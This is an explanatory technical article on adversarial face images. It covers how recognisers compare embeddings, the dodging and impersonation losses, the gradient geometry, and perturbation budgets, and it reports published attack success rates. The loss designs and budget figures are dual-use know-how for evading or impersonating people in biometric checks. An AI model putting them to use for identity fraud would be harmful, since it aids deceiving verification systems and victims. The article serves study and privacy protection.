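# Adversarial face images: the loss function, the gradient search, and the limits of fooling strong recognition networks

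## How face recognition networks compare faces

An adversarial face image is a photograph of a face that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a face recognition network no longer matches it to the person it shows, or matches it to somebody else. The topic belongs to both biometrics, the identification of people by bodily features such as faces and fingerprints, and machine learning, where an "adversarial example" is any input with small, calculated changes that make a neural network give a wrong answer.

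A face recognition network, or recogniser, is a neural network that turns a face image into an embedding, a list of numbers (often 512 of them) that represents the face. The network does not output a name; matching happens afterwards, by comparing embeddings. An altered photograph therefore fools the system only if its embedding fails to match the right person's or matches someone else's.

### From photograph to embedding

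Suppose a traveller uploads a phone photograph in which their face is about 900 pixels wide. A series of steps called the front end finds the face and converts it to a standard form before passing it to the recogniser.

A face detector runs first. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2025) mentions two common ones, the older MTCNN and the now popular RetinaFace. Both draw a box around each face and locate landmarks such as the eyes, nose and mouth. The front end then rotates, scales and shifts the picture until the landmarks match a fixed template, so that the eyes of every face fall on roughly the same pixels. This step is called alignment. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) cites a test in which alignment raised the accuracy of Google's recogniser FaceNet from 98.87% to 99.63%, eliminating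 about two-thirds of the errors.

Next, the front end crops out most of the hair and background and shrinks what remains. Input sizes have fallen over the years from 256×256 pixels to 112×112, a format that spread with the recogniser ArcFace. At that size, each side of the traveller's photograph shrinks about eightfold, so about 64 original pixels contribute to each pixel in the result. This can also blur out a fine alteration made to the full-size picture.

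The recogniser takes in the small crop, which is 112 × 112 pixels with three colour values each, or 37,632 numbers, and returns the embedding. Nobody can interpret an embedding one coordinate at a time. Kim and colleagues explain that the network blends every visible cue, including scars, expression and age, into one vector, and that it is hard to tell afterwards which feature of the face contributed to a match. The embedding's length of 512 is partly convention. Research they cite found that far fewer dimensions can capture the variation among faces, and FaceNet did better with 128 than with 512. Commercial systems may store several embeddings per face, along with notes on image quality.

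### Gallery, probe and threshold

At enrolment, a face recognition system processes a photograph of each known person and stores the resulting embedding. The stored embeddings make up the gallery, and a new image to be compared with them is called the probe. In one-to-one verification, as at a passport gate or when a phone unlocks, a person claims a particular identity and the system compares the probe only with the gallery entry for that identity. In one-to-many identification, there is no claim, and the system searches the whole gallery for the closest faces.

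The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings **a** and **b**:

cos(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) / (‖**a**‖ ‖**b**‖)

Cosine similarity divides the sum of the products of matching coordinates by the product of the two vectors' lengths, so it depends only on their directions. The value is 1 when the embeddings point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. In 512 dimensions, two directions picked at random are nearly always close to a right angle, with a cosine within about 0.1 of zero. A similarity of 0.5 between two photographs would therefore be very unlikely unless the faces had something in common.

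The system declares that two images show the same person when their cosine similarity exceeds a threshold, written τ. To choose τ, a developer runs the recogniser on many pairs of different people and finds the value that only a tolerable share of the pairs exceed. That share is the false-accept rate (FAR). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the main independent tests of face recognition, calls it the false match rate. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that the agency sets a separate threshold for each algorithm so that all of them run at the same rate. A similarity of 0.35 can therefore be a match on one recogniser and a non-match on another, so the number means little without the threshold and its FAR.

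Raising τ lowers the FAR, but it also makes the system reject more genuine pairs, such as two photographs of one person taken ten years apart. Testers measure this with the false non-match rate, the share of same-person pairs that the system rejects.

The FAR is also an average over pairs of strangers, some of whom look much more alike than others. NIST attributes false matches mainly to anatomical similarity, which better photography cannot remove, and finds that the false match rate differs by age, sex and region of birth. Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reports that these differences remain in the newest results. Two people of the same sex, age group and origin tend to start out closer to the threshold than two people drawn at random.

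Searching a gallery creates more chances for error than comparing two faces. If a search consists of N separate comparisons, the expected number of false matches is N times the FAR. With a FAR of one in a million and 12 million people in the gallery, each search would produce about twelve false matches, so an automated search needs a much stricter threshold than a passport gate does. NIST cautions that some search algorithms do not work as N separate comparisons, so this formula does not apply to them. Police investigators often use no threshold. The software ranks the gallery by similarity, and a human reviewer examines the top candidates. For this use, NIST recommends judging algorithms by rank alone.

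Larger galleries reduce accuracy even when the task is to rank candidates. Kim and colleagues added 10,000 people from outside the test to the 202-person gallery of a surveillance test. The share of searches that ranked the right person first fell from 62.0% to 48.4%.

### How training arranges the embeddings

The comparison works only if training teaches the network to place photographs of the same person close together in the space and photographs of different people far apart. The network must also do this for faces outside the training set, because almost none of the people a deployed system compares were in it.

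FaceNet's developers approached this directly. They trained on triplets of images, two of one person and one of another, and penalised the network unless the matching pair was closer by a set margin. The trouble is that most triplets picked at random are already easy and teach the network next to nothing. The dominant approach today treats training as a classification problem. Each person in the training set gets a class vector of their own, which the network learns along with everything else. Both the class vectors and the embeddings have length 1, so the score of an image for person j is just the cosine of the angle θⱼ between its embedding and that person's vector. For an image of person y, the loss (the number that training tries to make small) is

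L = −log [ exp(s cos θ_y) / Σⱼ exp(s cos θⱼ) ]

where s is a fixed scaling factor and the sum runs over everyone in the training set. The loss is small when the image's angle to its own class vector is much smaller than its angle to any other.

With this loss alone, an image counts as correctly classified even if it is only slightly closer to its own class vector than to a rival's, so each person's images may be only loosely clustered. A margin loss requires a larger gap by lowering the correct class's score. CosFace replaces cos θ_y with cos θ_y − m, and ArcFace replaces it with cos(θ_y + m), where m is the margin. For example, with a margin of 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees), ArcFace scores an image 40 degrees from its own class vector as if it were 69 degrees away. If the nearest rival vector is 60 degrees away, the image would be classified correctly without the margin, but with it the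 loss stays high and training keeps bringing the image and its class vector closer together. Over millions of images, this gathers each person's photographs into a narrow cone with empty space around it. A later variant, AdaFace, adjusts the margin to image quality so that faces too blurred to recognise disrupt training less.

After training, developers discard the class vectors and keep only the part of the network that computes embeddings. An attack on a deployed recogniser therefore has to change the angles between embeddings, because there are no class labels to target.

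### How accurate current recognisers are

Convolutional networks and vision transformers (ViTs) lead the public results. Convolutional networks, mostly variants of a design called ResNet, build up an image's features from small neighbourhoods of pixels. ViTs cut the image into patches and relate each patch to all the others. Phones need lighter networks, which often combine the two approaches. FaceLiVTv2 (Setyawan, Sun and colleagues, 2026), designed for mobile devices, uses convolutions in its early stages and adds transformer-like mixing in the later ones. It also ends in a 512-number embedding. Even the larger face recognition networks are small by the standards of current AI. Kim and colleagues report that the ViT-B design has 115 million parameters and processes about 640 faces a second on a consumer graphics card.

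For years the standard test was Labeled Faces in the Wild, a set of about 13,000 web photographs. The best recognisers now score above 99.8% on it, and it no longer separates good from very good. Researchers have moved on to harder sets, above all IJB-C, which has about 138,000 images and 11,000 videos of 3,531 people, with large variations in pose, lighting and quality. The customary figure is the share of same-person comparisons that a recogniser accepts at a FAR of 0.01%, or one in ten thousand. These are some of the results that Kim and colleagues compiled in 2025:

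| Recogniser | Architecture | Training set | Accepted at FAR 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | ResNet-101 | MS1MV2, 5.8 million images | 96.03% |
| AdaFace | ResNet-101 | MS1MV2, 5.8 million images | 97.09% |
| PartialFC | ResNet-101 | WebFace4M, 4.2 million images | 97.22% |
| PartialFC | ResNet-101 | WebFace12M, 12 million images | 97.58% |
| PartialFC | ResNet-101 | WebFace42M, 42 million images | 97.82% |
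| PartialFC | ViT-B | WebFace42M, 42 million images | 97.90% |
| PartialFC | ResNet-200 | WebFace42M, 42 million images | 97.97% |
| UniTSFace | ViT-L | WebFace42M, 42 million images | 97.99% |

PartialFC is a method for ArcFace-style training on very large numbers of people, and its first three rows differ only in the training data. Using ten times as many images cut the misses from 2.78% to 2.18%. The choice between a convolutional network and a transformer matters less, with all four results on the largest training set within 0.2 percentage points of each other. Kim and colleagues report that the gains from more data level off at about 42 million images and two million people. Very poor images remain hard to recognise. On TinyFace, where faces average 20×16 pixels, the best recogniser ranks the right person first in 75.8% of searches.

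Public benchmarks leave out most commercial systems. NIST tests those on operational pictures that developers cannot obtain, such as mugshots, visa photographs and images from border kiosks. NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* explains that the test, formerly FRVT, became the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE) when the institute split recognition from other kinds of face analysis. The default false match rate in its one-to-one track is one in a million, a hundred times stricter than the usual rate on IJB-C. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that more than 350 algorithms had entered that track by March 2026. Iris ID's algorithm ranked 112th at comparing border photographs with each other and missed 1.08% of genuine pairs, so more than a hundred algorithms had a miss rate of around 1% or less at that threshold.

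The leading algorithms are well below that. ID Tech's *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reported that in July 2024 NEC's algorithm missed 0.15% of the people it should have found in a one-to-many search, at a setting where one in a thousand searches for someone not in the gallery returned a false match. Kim and colleagues give 0.13% as the best miss rate for searches that match border photographs with visa photographs. Accuracy has improved since. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that its new algorithm came first in most of NIST's search tests, including one with 12 million people in the gallery, and made over 40% fewer errors on the visa and border test than the company's 2025 entry. Comparisons across years need some care, though, because NIST suspended testing in the summer of 2025, partly to bring in new datasets (Biometric Update, *NIST face,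 iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade*).

In the talk *Challenges and Opportunities in Face Recognition*, Klare (2025), a scientist at the vendor ROC, compared the ten best algorithms of the previous three years with the ten best older ones. The newer algorithms had less than a third of the error rate on faces turned more than 45 degrees from the camera, but almost the same error rate on mugshots. Klare wondered whether some of the remaining mugshot errors were due to mislabelled photographs or identical twins.

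The leading face recognition systems are close in accuracy, and their rankings change quickly. In *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening*, Singal (2026) reported that gaps between vendors were narrowing in August 2026. A month later, a little-known American developer, TrueSight Laboratories, came in near the top of the search rankings, which Singal (2026) treated as a surprise in *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy’s multidimensionality*. If someone prepares a photograph to fool today's best recognisers, different systems may lead the rankings within months. All of these scores also come from ordinary photographs, so they don't measure how hard a recogniser is to fool.

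### Adversarial images and the people who make them

An adversarial image is x + δ, where x is the original photograph and δ is the perturbation, the change made to its pixels. Its maker wants δ to be small, so that the image still looks like the original, and wants the embedding of x + δ to be far from the embedding of x.

The attacker's aim determines where the image's embedding should move. In dodging, which Kilany and Mahfouz call obfuscation, the image's cosine similarity to its own subject's gallery entries must fall below τ. In impersonation, its similarity to a particular other person's entry must rise above τ. Impersonation is generally harder because the embedding must move close to that person's, whereas in dodging it can move in any direction away from the subject's. Raising τ makes dodging easier and impersonation harder. If a human reviewer works from a ranked list without a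 threshold, dodging succeeds only when enough strangers rank above the subject to push the subject off the list.

How someone finds a suitable δ depends on what they know about the recogniser. In the white-box setting, they have the network's architecture and parameters, so they can calculate δ using its gradients, which give the direction and rate at which the similarity changes as each pixel changes. In the black-box setting, the gradients are not available, so they usually compute δ on another recogniser, called a surrogate, and hope that the result also fools the target network. Kilany and Mahfouz describe a case in between, where someone with temporary access to a network trains a second network to produce perturbations and afterwards no longer needs the first.

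The strongest recognisers are black boxes to most people outside the companies that build them. Kim and colleagues observe that strong academic models come close to the top of NIST's rankings, but that the very best systems usually come from industry. They suggest that larger private training sets and unpublished refinements may explain the difference, and add that commercial systems can run several networks together.

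People make adversarial face images for different reasons, and some want privacy. Companies and researchers have collected huge numbers of face photographs from the web, often without asking the people in them. The largest known database reportedly holds 50 billion faces. The creators of MS-Celeb-1M and VGGFace2, two of the best-known research collections, no longer offer them because the subjects had not consented. People who alter their pictures before posting them hope that recognisers used with such a database will fail to match those pictures to other photographs of the same person. This is dodging, nearly always in the black-box setting. The picture stays online while the recognisers change, so an alteration that works at first may later fail.

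Security researchers also make adversarial face images, to find weaknesses before someone else does. They often have white-box access to the network, and they can train it on the images they make, a defence called adversarial training. Kilany and Mahfouz note that this protects against the attacks used in training but can leave the network vulnerable to other attacks.

A fraudster who applies for a second passport or driving licence under an alias needs to avoid a match with the first, while one who goes after someone else's bank account needs to produce a match. Klare considers injection the biggest threat to remote identity checks, bigger than deepfakes themselves. In an injection attack, the fraudster bypasses the camera and feeds an image straight into the verification software. Klare had deepfakes and stolen photographs in mind, but an adversarial image injected the same way would reach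 the front end with its perturbation intact. Printing the image and capturing it with a camera would remove part of the perturbation.

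## Turning "not recognised" into a loss function

Kwon and Zhang (2025) state the aim of dodging most literally in *MASQUE*, a method that protects photographs with digital makeup. They seek to maximise the share of altered photographs that a recogniser gets wrong, while keeping the average visible change under a limit. That share is the right final measure, but it doesn't help find the perturbation δ. Changing one pixel slightly almost never changes a yes-or-no decision, so the gradient of the decision is zero nearly everywhere. Gradient descent needs a number that varies smoothly with the pixels, such as the cosine similarity on which the decision is based. Designing a loss mostly means choosing which similarities to raise and which to lower.

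### The two basic losses

Let f(x) be the embedding of an image x, **r** a reference embedding of the subject, and **t** an embedding of the person to impersonate. The maker of the image looks for the δ that minimises one of these losses:

Dodging: L(δ) = cos(f(x + δ), **r**)

Impersonation: L(δ) = −cos(f(x + δ), **t**)

In both cases δ has to stay within a limit, usually a maximum change of ε to any pixel value. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Face Recognition* (2021), Zheng, Fan and colleagues designed stickers to wear on the forehead. They rescaled the losses to (1 + cos)/2 and (1 − cos)/2, which makes both run from 0 to 1 without changing the best δ.

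Many papers use squared distance instead of the cosine. If two embeddings **a** and **b** have length 1, then

‖**a** − **b**‖² = ‖**a**‖² + ‖**b**‖² − 2 **a** · **b** = 2 − 2 cos(**a**, **b**)

A cosine threshold of 0.18 is therefore equivalent to a squared-distance threshold of 1.64. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Impersonation and Dodging Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, scale embeddings to length 1 and then minimise either the squared distance to the target person or minus the squared distance to the subject. These losses have the same minima as the cosine versions. Their gradients are twice as large, which makes no difference to an attack that uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient.

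Squared distance and cosine similarity can disagree when the embeddings keep their original lengths. *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (Rozsa, Günther and Boult, 2016) tried an early attack called LOTS on the VGG Face network. LOTS minimises half the squared distance between unscaled embeddings. Part of the reduction in distance can therefore come from making the embedding longer or shorter, which has no effect on a system that compares cosines.

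### The gradient as a turn

Write **a** for the embedding of the altered image, **b** for the reference, and θ for the angle between them. A hat marks a vector scaled to length 1. The gradient of the cosine with respect to **a** is

∇ₐ cos(**a**, **b**) = (**b̂** − cos θ **â**) / ‖**a**‖

The formula takes the direction of the reference and subtracts the part that lies along **a**. The remainder is at right angles to **a**, so a small step along it turns the embedding towards the reference and barely changes its length. Impersonation follows the gradient towards **t**. Dodging goes against the gradient for **r**, which turns the embedding away from the reference. Backpropagation then applies the chain rule through the network's layers to find which way to change each pixel to produce the desired turn.

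For example, in two dimensions, if **a** = (1, 0) and **b** = (0.6, 0.8), their cosine is 0.6 and its gradient with respect to **a** is (0.6, 0.8) − 0.6 × (1, 0) = (0, 0.8). Subtracting a tenth of the gradient from **a** gives (1, −0.08) and lowers the cosine to 0.53.

The gradient's length is sin θ / ‖**a**‖. It is greatest when the two embeddings are at right angles, which is roughly where impersonating a stranger begins. It is zero when they coincide, as they do at the start of dodging if the reference is the photograph that the maker is about to alter. The similarity is then at its maximum of 1, and the gradient gives no direction in which to reduce it. Squared distance also has a zero gradient there. Starting from a small random perturbation avoids this problem, as does using a different photograph of the subject as the reference.

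### How far each attack has to turn

Suppose all embeddings have length 1, the match threshold τ is 0.18, and the embedding of the person to impersonate is at right angles to the subject's, as a typical stranger's nearly is. The unaltered photograph has a similarity of 1 to itself, so to dodge a match with it, the altered photograph's embedding has to turn by arccos 0.18, or about 79.6°. To match the stranger, it has to come within 79.6° of an embedding 90° away, so it has to turn only about 10.4°. Its similarity to the subject is then cos 10.4°, or about 0.98.

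| Turn towards the stranger | Similarity to the subject | Similarity to the stranger | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 | subject |
| just over 10.4° | 0.98 | 0.18 | both |
| 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 | both |
| just over 79.6° | 0.18 | 0.98 | stranger |
| 90° | 0.00 | 1.00 | stranger |
| 135° | −0.71 | 0.71 | stranger |

Between 10.4° and 79.6°, the system matches the image to both people, so a successful impersonation does not imply a successful dodge. It would in an ordinary classifier, which gives each image only one label. Face recognition compares images in pairs, so one image can match several people. For two people at right angles, the overlap would disappear only at a threshold of about 0.71 or higher.

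The small turn does not make impersonation easier than dodging in practice. The angle does not measure how much the pixels must change, and dodging can still use more directions. The gallery photograph is also usually different from the one under attack. If their similarity starts at 0.47, they are already 62° apart, and a further 18° directly away is enough to dodge. A stricter threshold also narrows the gap between the two turns. At τ = 0.4, the turns in the example become 66.4° for dodging and 23.6° for impersonation.

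### Do impersonation images also dodge?

Zhou and colleagues tested this directly. They took pairs of people from Labeled Faces in the Wild and CelebA-HQ, a set of high-resolution celebrity photographs, and ran seven published attacks in their impersonation form. Each attack used one of three recognisers as the surrogate and took up to 200 steps, with no pixel value changing by more than 10. They then counted how often each recogniser failed to match the image to the person it really showed, at a FAR of 0.1%. These are the dodging success rates on Labeled Faces in the Wild for DI, an attack that randomly transforms the image at every step:

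| Surrogate | Tested on IR152 | Tested on FaceNet | Tested on MobileFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| IR152 | 95.4% | 5.8% | 0.2% |
| FaceNet | 5.3% | 99.8% | 3.1% |
| MobileFace | 2.2% | 18.2% | 99.2% |

Across all seven attacks and both datasets, no impersonation attack dodged an unseen network more than 18.2% of the time. The geometry of the sphere suggests that this is because the same perturbation turns the embedding less on an unseen network than on the surrogate. On the surrogate, many steps move the embedding most of the way to the target person, and so well away from the subject. On another network, the embedding sometimes turns far enough to match the target person but rarely far enough to stop matching the subject. The DI images from MobileFace succeeded at impersonation on unseen networks 25.6% of the time on average, well above the 2.2% and 18.2% for dodging.

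One remedy is to minimise both losses together, as λ × impersonation loss + dodging loss, where λ sets the balance. For the MobileFace images, this raised dodging from 2.2% to 3.9% on IR152 and from 18.2% to 26.5% on FaceNet, with impersonation almost unchanged. The two terms conflict because both rely on the same limited pixel changes. Zhou and colleagues reduce the conflict by replacing the smallest pixel changes, which matter least, with changes computed at a lower λ. Dodging then reached 7.3% on IR152 and 36.4% on FaceNet, but both networks still recognised the true subject in most of the images.

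Kwon and Zhang ran a later test with an easier form of dodging, in which the gallery held a different photograph of the subject and the FAR was 1%. They used 100 people from each of two datasets, and each of four recognisers served in turn as the unseen network. Unaltered photographs failed to match 12.4% of the time. Two makeup methods built for impersonation, AMT-GAN and DiffAM, dodged 32.1% and 48.8% of the time. Clip2Protect dodged 18.9% of the time with its impersonation loss and 34.3% with its dodging loss. This is the cleanest comparison of the two aims, because the other methods differ in much more than the loss. MASQUE itself, which has no target person, dodged 84.9% of the time.

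### Choosing the reference

The simplest reference for dodging is the photograph under attack, since everyone who wants to protect a picture has it. But δ may then move the embedding away from that one photograph more than from the person. Croft, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, measured the difference on 3,000 photographs of 300 people, with ArcFace as both surrogate and target network. One attack they tested, LowKey, maximises the squared distance from the original photograph for both the altered image and a blurred copy of it. It lowered the average similarity to the original to −0.58, but to nine other photographs of the subject only to −0.25. Those nine started at about 0.47, judging from a run in which another attack hardly moved the embedding. LowKey therefore moved the embedding about 125°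 from the original but only about 42° further from the others. That was still enough to dodge nearly every time on the network LowKey had used.

Another photograph of the subject makes a better reference, at least for MASQUE. Its dodging rate was 84.9% with such a guide and 72.0% without one. This is partly because MASQUE edits faces with a diffusion model that works to reproduce the original picture, so a loss that moves the result away from that picture works against the model. Kwon and Zhang also tried flipped and shifted copies of the original as guides and found only limited improvement. The guide apparently needs to be a separate photograph, which not everyone will have.

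With many photographs, the maker can average their embeddings, which cancels some of the variation in pose, expression and lighting. If any two photographs of a person have a similarity of c, the average of a large number has a similarity of about √c to a new one, so 0.47 becomes 0.69. Rozsa and colleagues used averages of up to 50 photographs as targets for LOTS. With full access to the network, they altered photographs of six people from outside the dataset to match all 2,622 identities in it, at a FAR of 0.1%. They did not try averages as references for dodging, although the same arithmetic should apply.

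Someone who wants privacy can also alter their image to match another person, hoping it will no longer match them. *Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues against this because the subject may remain the second-best match, where anyone who reads down the list of results will find them. It also objects that the method lets a user pick a real person and plant false evidence against them. *Towards Face Encryption by Generating Adversarial Identity Masks* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2020), which introduced TIP-IM, raises the opposite concern, that an image with no set target might match an arbitrary stranger. It proposes targets who have given permission or who do not exist, and found that computer-generated faces worked as targets too.

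TIP-IM combines a target with a push away from the subject. Its loss is the squared distance to the target minus the squared distance to the original photograph. For embeddings of length 1 this equals

2 cos(f(x + δ), **r**) − 2 cos(f(x + δ), **t**)

In the sphere example, the plain impersonation loss is lowest after a turn of 90°, exactly at the target. The TIP-IM loss also falls with distance from the subject, so it is lowest at 135°, where the similarity to the target has dropped to 0.71 but the similarity to the subject is −0.71.

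The method also uses ten candidate targets instead of one. At each step it tries a move towards each candidate and keeps the result that is closer to a target than to the original by the widest margin. Yang and colleagues tested this on 500 people, with a gallery of more than a thousand identities and ArcFace as the surrogate. On MobileFace, an attack on a single target put that target first in the search results 16.8% of the time. Moving towards the centre of all ten raised this to 36.8%, and choosing the best candidate at each step raised it to 69.8%. The centre may have done worse because it doesn't match any real person's face.

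The choice of target mattered much less for dodging. The single-target attack pushed the subject out of first place in 67.6% of searches, and TIP-IM did so in 79.4%. These rates are far above those of Zhou and colleagues, partly because the test is easier. It has no threshold, so the attack succeeds whenever anyone else in the gallery ranks first. The results also support the concern about second-best matches. TIP-IM kept the subject out of the top five in only 68.8% of searches, so in about one search in ten the subject lost first place but stayed in the top five.

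### Stopping at the threshold or going past it

The losses so far keep falling as long as the similarity keeps moving the right way. A hinge loss instead becomes zero once the image has succeeded. For impersonation it is [τ − cos(f(x + δ), **t**)]₊, and for dodging it is [cos(f(x + δ), **r**) − τ]₊, where [z]₊ is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Past the threshold its gradient is zero, so the attack stops changing the image or changes it only to reduce other terms in the loss, such as one for appearance. LOTS gets a similar effect by checking after each step whether the image matches and stopping as soon as it does.

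An image that barely passes when compared with one photograph of a person may fail against another. In *Similarity-based Gray-box Adversarial Attack Against Deep Face Recognition*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022) studied an attacker who knows the network and has one photograph of the target person, but not the one stored in the system. They compared their own attack, SGADV, which keeps reducing the distance until it stops falling, with four attacks whose loss stops changing once the image passes the threshold. For each of 158 target people, they used ten photographs, computed an altered image from each one, and tested that image against the other nine.

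On FaceNet, the images made by SGADV and by PGD, a standard attack, always matched the photograph used to make them. Against the other nine photographs, PGD succeeded 17.3% of the time and SGADV 98.7%. On a second network, the rates were 15.2% and 93.2%. On a scale from 0 to 1, with the threshold at 0.297, PGD's images ended at an average distance of 0.283 and SGADV's at 0.003, which explains the gap. PGD was also limited to 40 steps and SGADV to 1,000, but PGD had no gradient past the threshold, so more steps would have changed little.

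Wang and colleagues offer a geometric argument. If the threshold distance is D, an altered image that stops just within D of the known photograph can be as far as 2D from another photograph of the same person. If the distances were spread evenly from 0 to 2D, the attack would succeed about half the time. The measured rate is only 17%, probably because the space has 512 dimensions. In that many dimensions, the offsets from the known photograph to the altered image and to the other photograph are usually close to a right angle, so by Pythagoras the distance between those two images is usually more than D. An altered image very close to the known photograph avoids this problem because it matches nearly everything that photograph would match.

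Going further added little time or distortion in this test. SGADV took 2.9 seconds per image against PGD's 0.7, and scored 0.855 against 0.867 on a standard measure of similarity to the original picture, where 1 means identical. The attack that changed the picture least scored 0.999, but it succeeded against only 10.7% of the other photographs. As a compromise, a designer can keep the hinge and add a safety margin Δ, so that the impersonation loss becomes [τ + Δ − cos(f(x + δ), **t**)]₊. The image fails if the margin is too small to cover everything the designer can't check, including the photographs in the gallery and the behaviour of an unseen network, but a margin larger than necessary changes the picture more than it needs to.

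### A current example: Adv-TGD

Recent attacks combine several of these pieces. Adv-TGD, which Ahmadieh and Karimian (2026), in *Adv-TGD*, published in June, is an impersonation attack that redraws the face with the image generator Stable Diffusion. It has no pixel budget. For every pair of source and target faces, it makes 65 adjustments to a small set of extra weights in the generator, and the loss guides those adjustments:

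L = λ_ε L_ε + s(i) (λ_id L_id + λ_dir D + λ_src S) + λ_txt(i) L_txt

The λs are weights, i is the step number, and s(i) grows during the run so that the identity terms take effect gradually and do not ruin the face at the start.

Stable Diffusion works by predicting the noise in a noisy picture and removing it. The denoising term, **L_ε**, is the squared error of that prediction within the face region. It keeps the generator producing a natural face that resembles the source.

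**L_id**, the identity term, is the impersonation hinge with a margin, [τ + Δ − cos]₊, averaged over several surrogates. The paper's text describes a "softmin", which would give extra weight to some surrogates, but its formula is a plain average. With τ = 0.18 and Δ = 0.05, a turn of 13.3° would satisfy the hinge in the sphere example, with the similarity to the source still at 0.97.

The directional term, **D**, equals 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, one from the source embedding to the current embedding and the other from the source embedding to the target. Ahmadieh and Karimian present it as a way to keep the identity changing in the direction of the target. It also keeps moving the embedding toward the target after the hinge term reaches zero. All the embeddings lie on a sphere, and a straight line from the source through the target meets the sphere only at those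 two points, so D reaches zero only at the target.

**The source-suppression term, S,** is a dodging hinge, [cos(f(Î), **r**) − m]₊, where Î is the generated image, **r** is the source embedding and m is a tolerance. It addresses the case in the sphere example where the image matches both people. Its effect depends on m, because the hinge is zero once the similarity to the source falls to m.

The text term, **L_txt**, relies on a short description of the target's face written by a vision-language model. CLIP, a network that embeds pictures and text in a common space, measures how well the generated face fits the description. The term is used only in the last steps, to refine details such as hair and glasses.

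Ahmadieh and Karimian removed some of the terms one at a time and measured impersonation against IR152 at a FAR of 1%. The full loss succeeded 91.0% of the time. The rate fell to 87.8% without the text term, 86.2% without the directional term, and 84.6% without source suppression, the dodging term. Source suppression therefore helped impersonation more than either of the other two, perhaps because moving away from the source leaves more room to approach the target. But the differences are only a few points and come from one sample of faces and one recogniser. In the main test, with each of four recognisers held out in turn as the unseen network, Adv-TGD averaged 85.9%, with a low of 63.4% on FaceNet. The paper reports impersonation rates but no dodging rates, so we don't know how many of the successful images would still match the person in the original photograph.

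## What may be changed in the image

If the image can be changed without limit, both basic losses have useless solutions. Replacing the image with a photograph of the target person minimises the impersonation loss, and covering the face with a black square is enough to dodge recognition. The altered image has to remain a usable picture of its subject. Designers enforce this with a hard bound on the perturbation or a penalty in the loss for visible difference. Some recent methods use neither and rely on an image generator to keep the face natural.

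### A bound on every pixel

The commonest bound caps the change to each colour value:

|δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

Papers usually put pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, so a budget of 8/255 allows a change of up to 8 steps on the 0–255 scale of an ordinary image file. A red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. With a budget of 16/255, the range is 104 to 136.

This condition limits the ℓ∞ norm of δ, its largest absolute entry. In *Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible*, Wang and colleagues give a general form that also allows other norms. The ℓ2 norm, for example, is the square root of the sum of squared changes, so a few pixels can change a lot if the rest hardly change. A designer can also limit how many pixels change. The SEAL method in *Location Matters* (2026) alters only a fixed number of pixels, each within a limit ε. SEAL is meant to stop image generators from learning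 a person's face, and it has not been shown to fool recognisers.

Small differences in the budget matter a great deal. Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026), in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, ran MI-FGSM, a standard gradient attack, on 300 photographs with six budgets. Each of four recognisers served in turn as the unseen network, at a FAR of 1%:

| Budget | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 | 21/255 | 26/255 | 32/255 |
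|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dodging success | 3.2% | 25.2% | 59.6% | 84.5% | 93.2% | 96.3% |

When whole photographs were shrunk without cropping, the attack almost never worked with a budget of 8/255 but worked more than half the time with 16/255. An ordinary front end, which aligns and crops the face, lowered the success rate at 16/255 to about 37%, because fine-grained noise survives resizing less well than smooth changes do.

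A pixel bound does not depend on what the picture shows. A bound of 16 forbids shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel, which is invisible but changes the values along every sharp edge by far more than 16. The same bound allows speckle of 16 steps on a smooth cheek, which is easy to see.

### A penalty for visible difference

The alternative is to let the pixels change freely and add a charge for the difference that people would see:

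L(δ) = L_id(δ) + λ V(x, x + δ)

L_id is a dodging or impersonation loss, V measures the visible difference between the two images, and λ sets how heavily that difference is penalized. Mean squared pixel difference would work as V but has the same weakness as the pixel bound. Many methods instead compare a neural network's internal representations of the two images.

The best-known measure of this kind is LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), which dates from 2018. It runs both images through a network trained to classify objects and takes the activations at several layers. At each position in a layer, it scales the activations to length 1 and compares them:

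LPIPS(x, x′) = Σ_l (1/N_l) Σ_p ‖w_l ⊙ (F_lp(x) − F_lp(x′))‖²

F_lp(x) is the scaled activation vector at layer l and position p, N_l is the number of positions, and w_l holds one weight per channel. The LPIPS weights w_l were fitted to human judgements about which of two distorted patches looked closer to an original. Identical images score 0, and higher scores mean a more visible difference.

To see the effect of λ, suppose that a change of size d lowers the identity loss by kd and adds d² to the visible difference. The total, −kd + λd², is smallest at d = k/(2λ), so doubling λ halves the change. This halves the progress on identity and cuts the visible difference to a quarter. With a hard bound, no pixel changes by more than ε, but the attack tends to use all of the allowed change because the loss doesn't reward using less. A penalty guarantees no maximum, and the visible change varies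 from one photograph to the next.

The choice of V matters because the usual measures give conflicting results. In *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image*, Yahn, Ilhan and colleagues (2026) compared several methods, including their own, FaceCloak, on 1,000 celebrity photographs. They reported peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which can be converted to a typical pixel change on a scale of 0 to 255. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares local brightness, contrast and structure, and equals 1 for identical images.

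| Method | Kind of change | Typical pixel change | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIP-IM | pixel noise | about 6 | 0.92 | 0.18 |
| FaceCloak | pixel noise | about 6 | 0.81 | 0.13 |
| Adv-CPG | generated portrait | about 8 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| DiffAM | makeup | about 25 | 0.88 | 0.14 |
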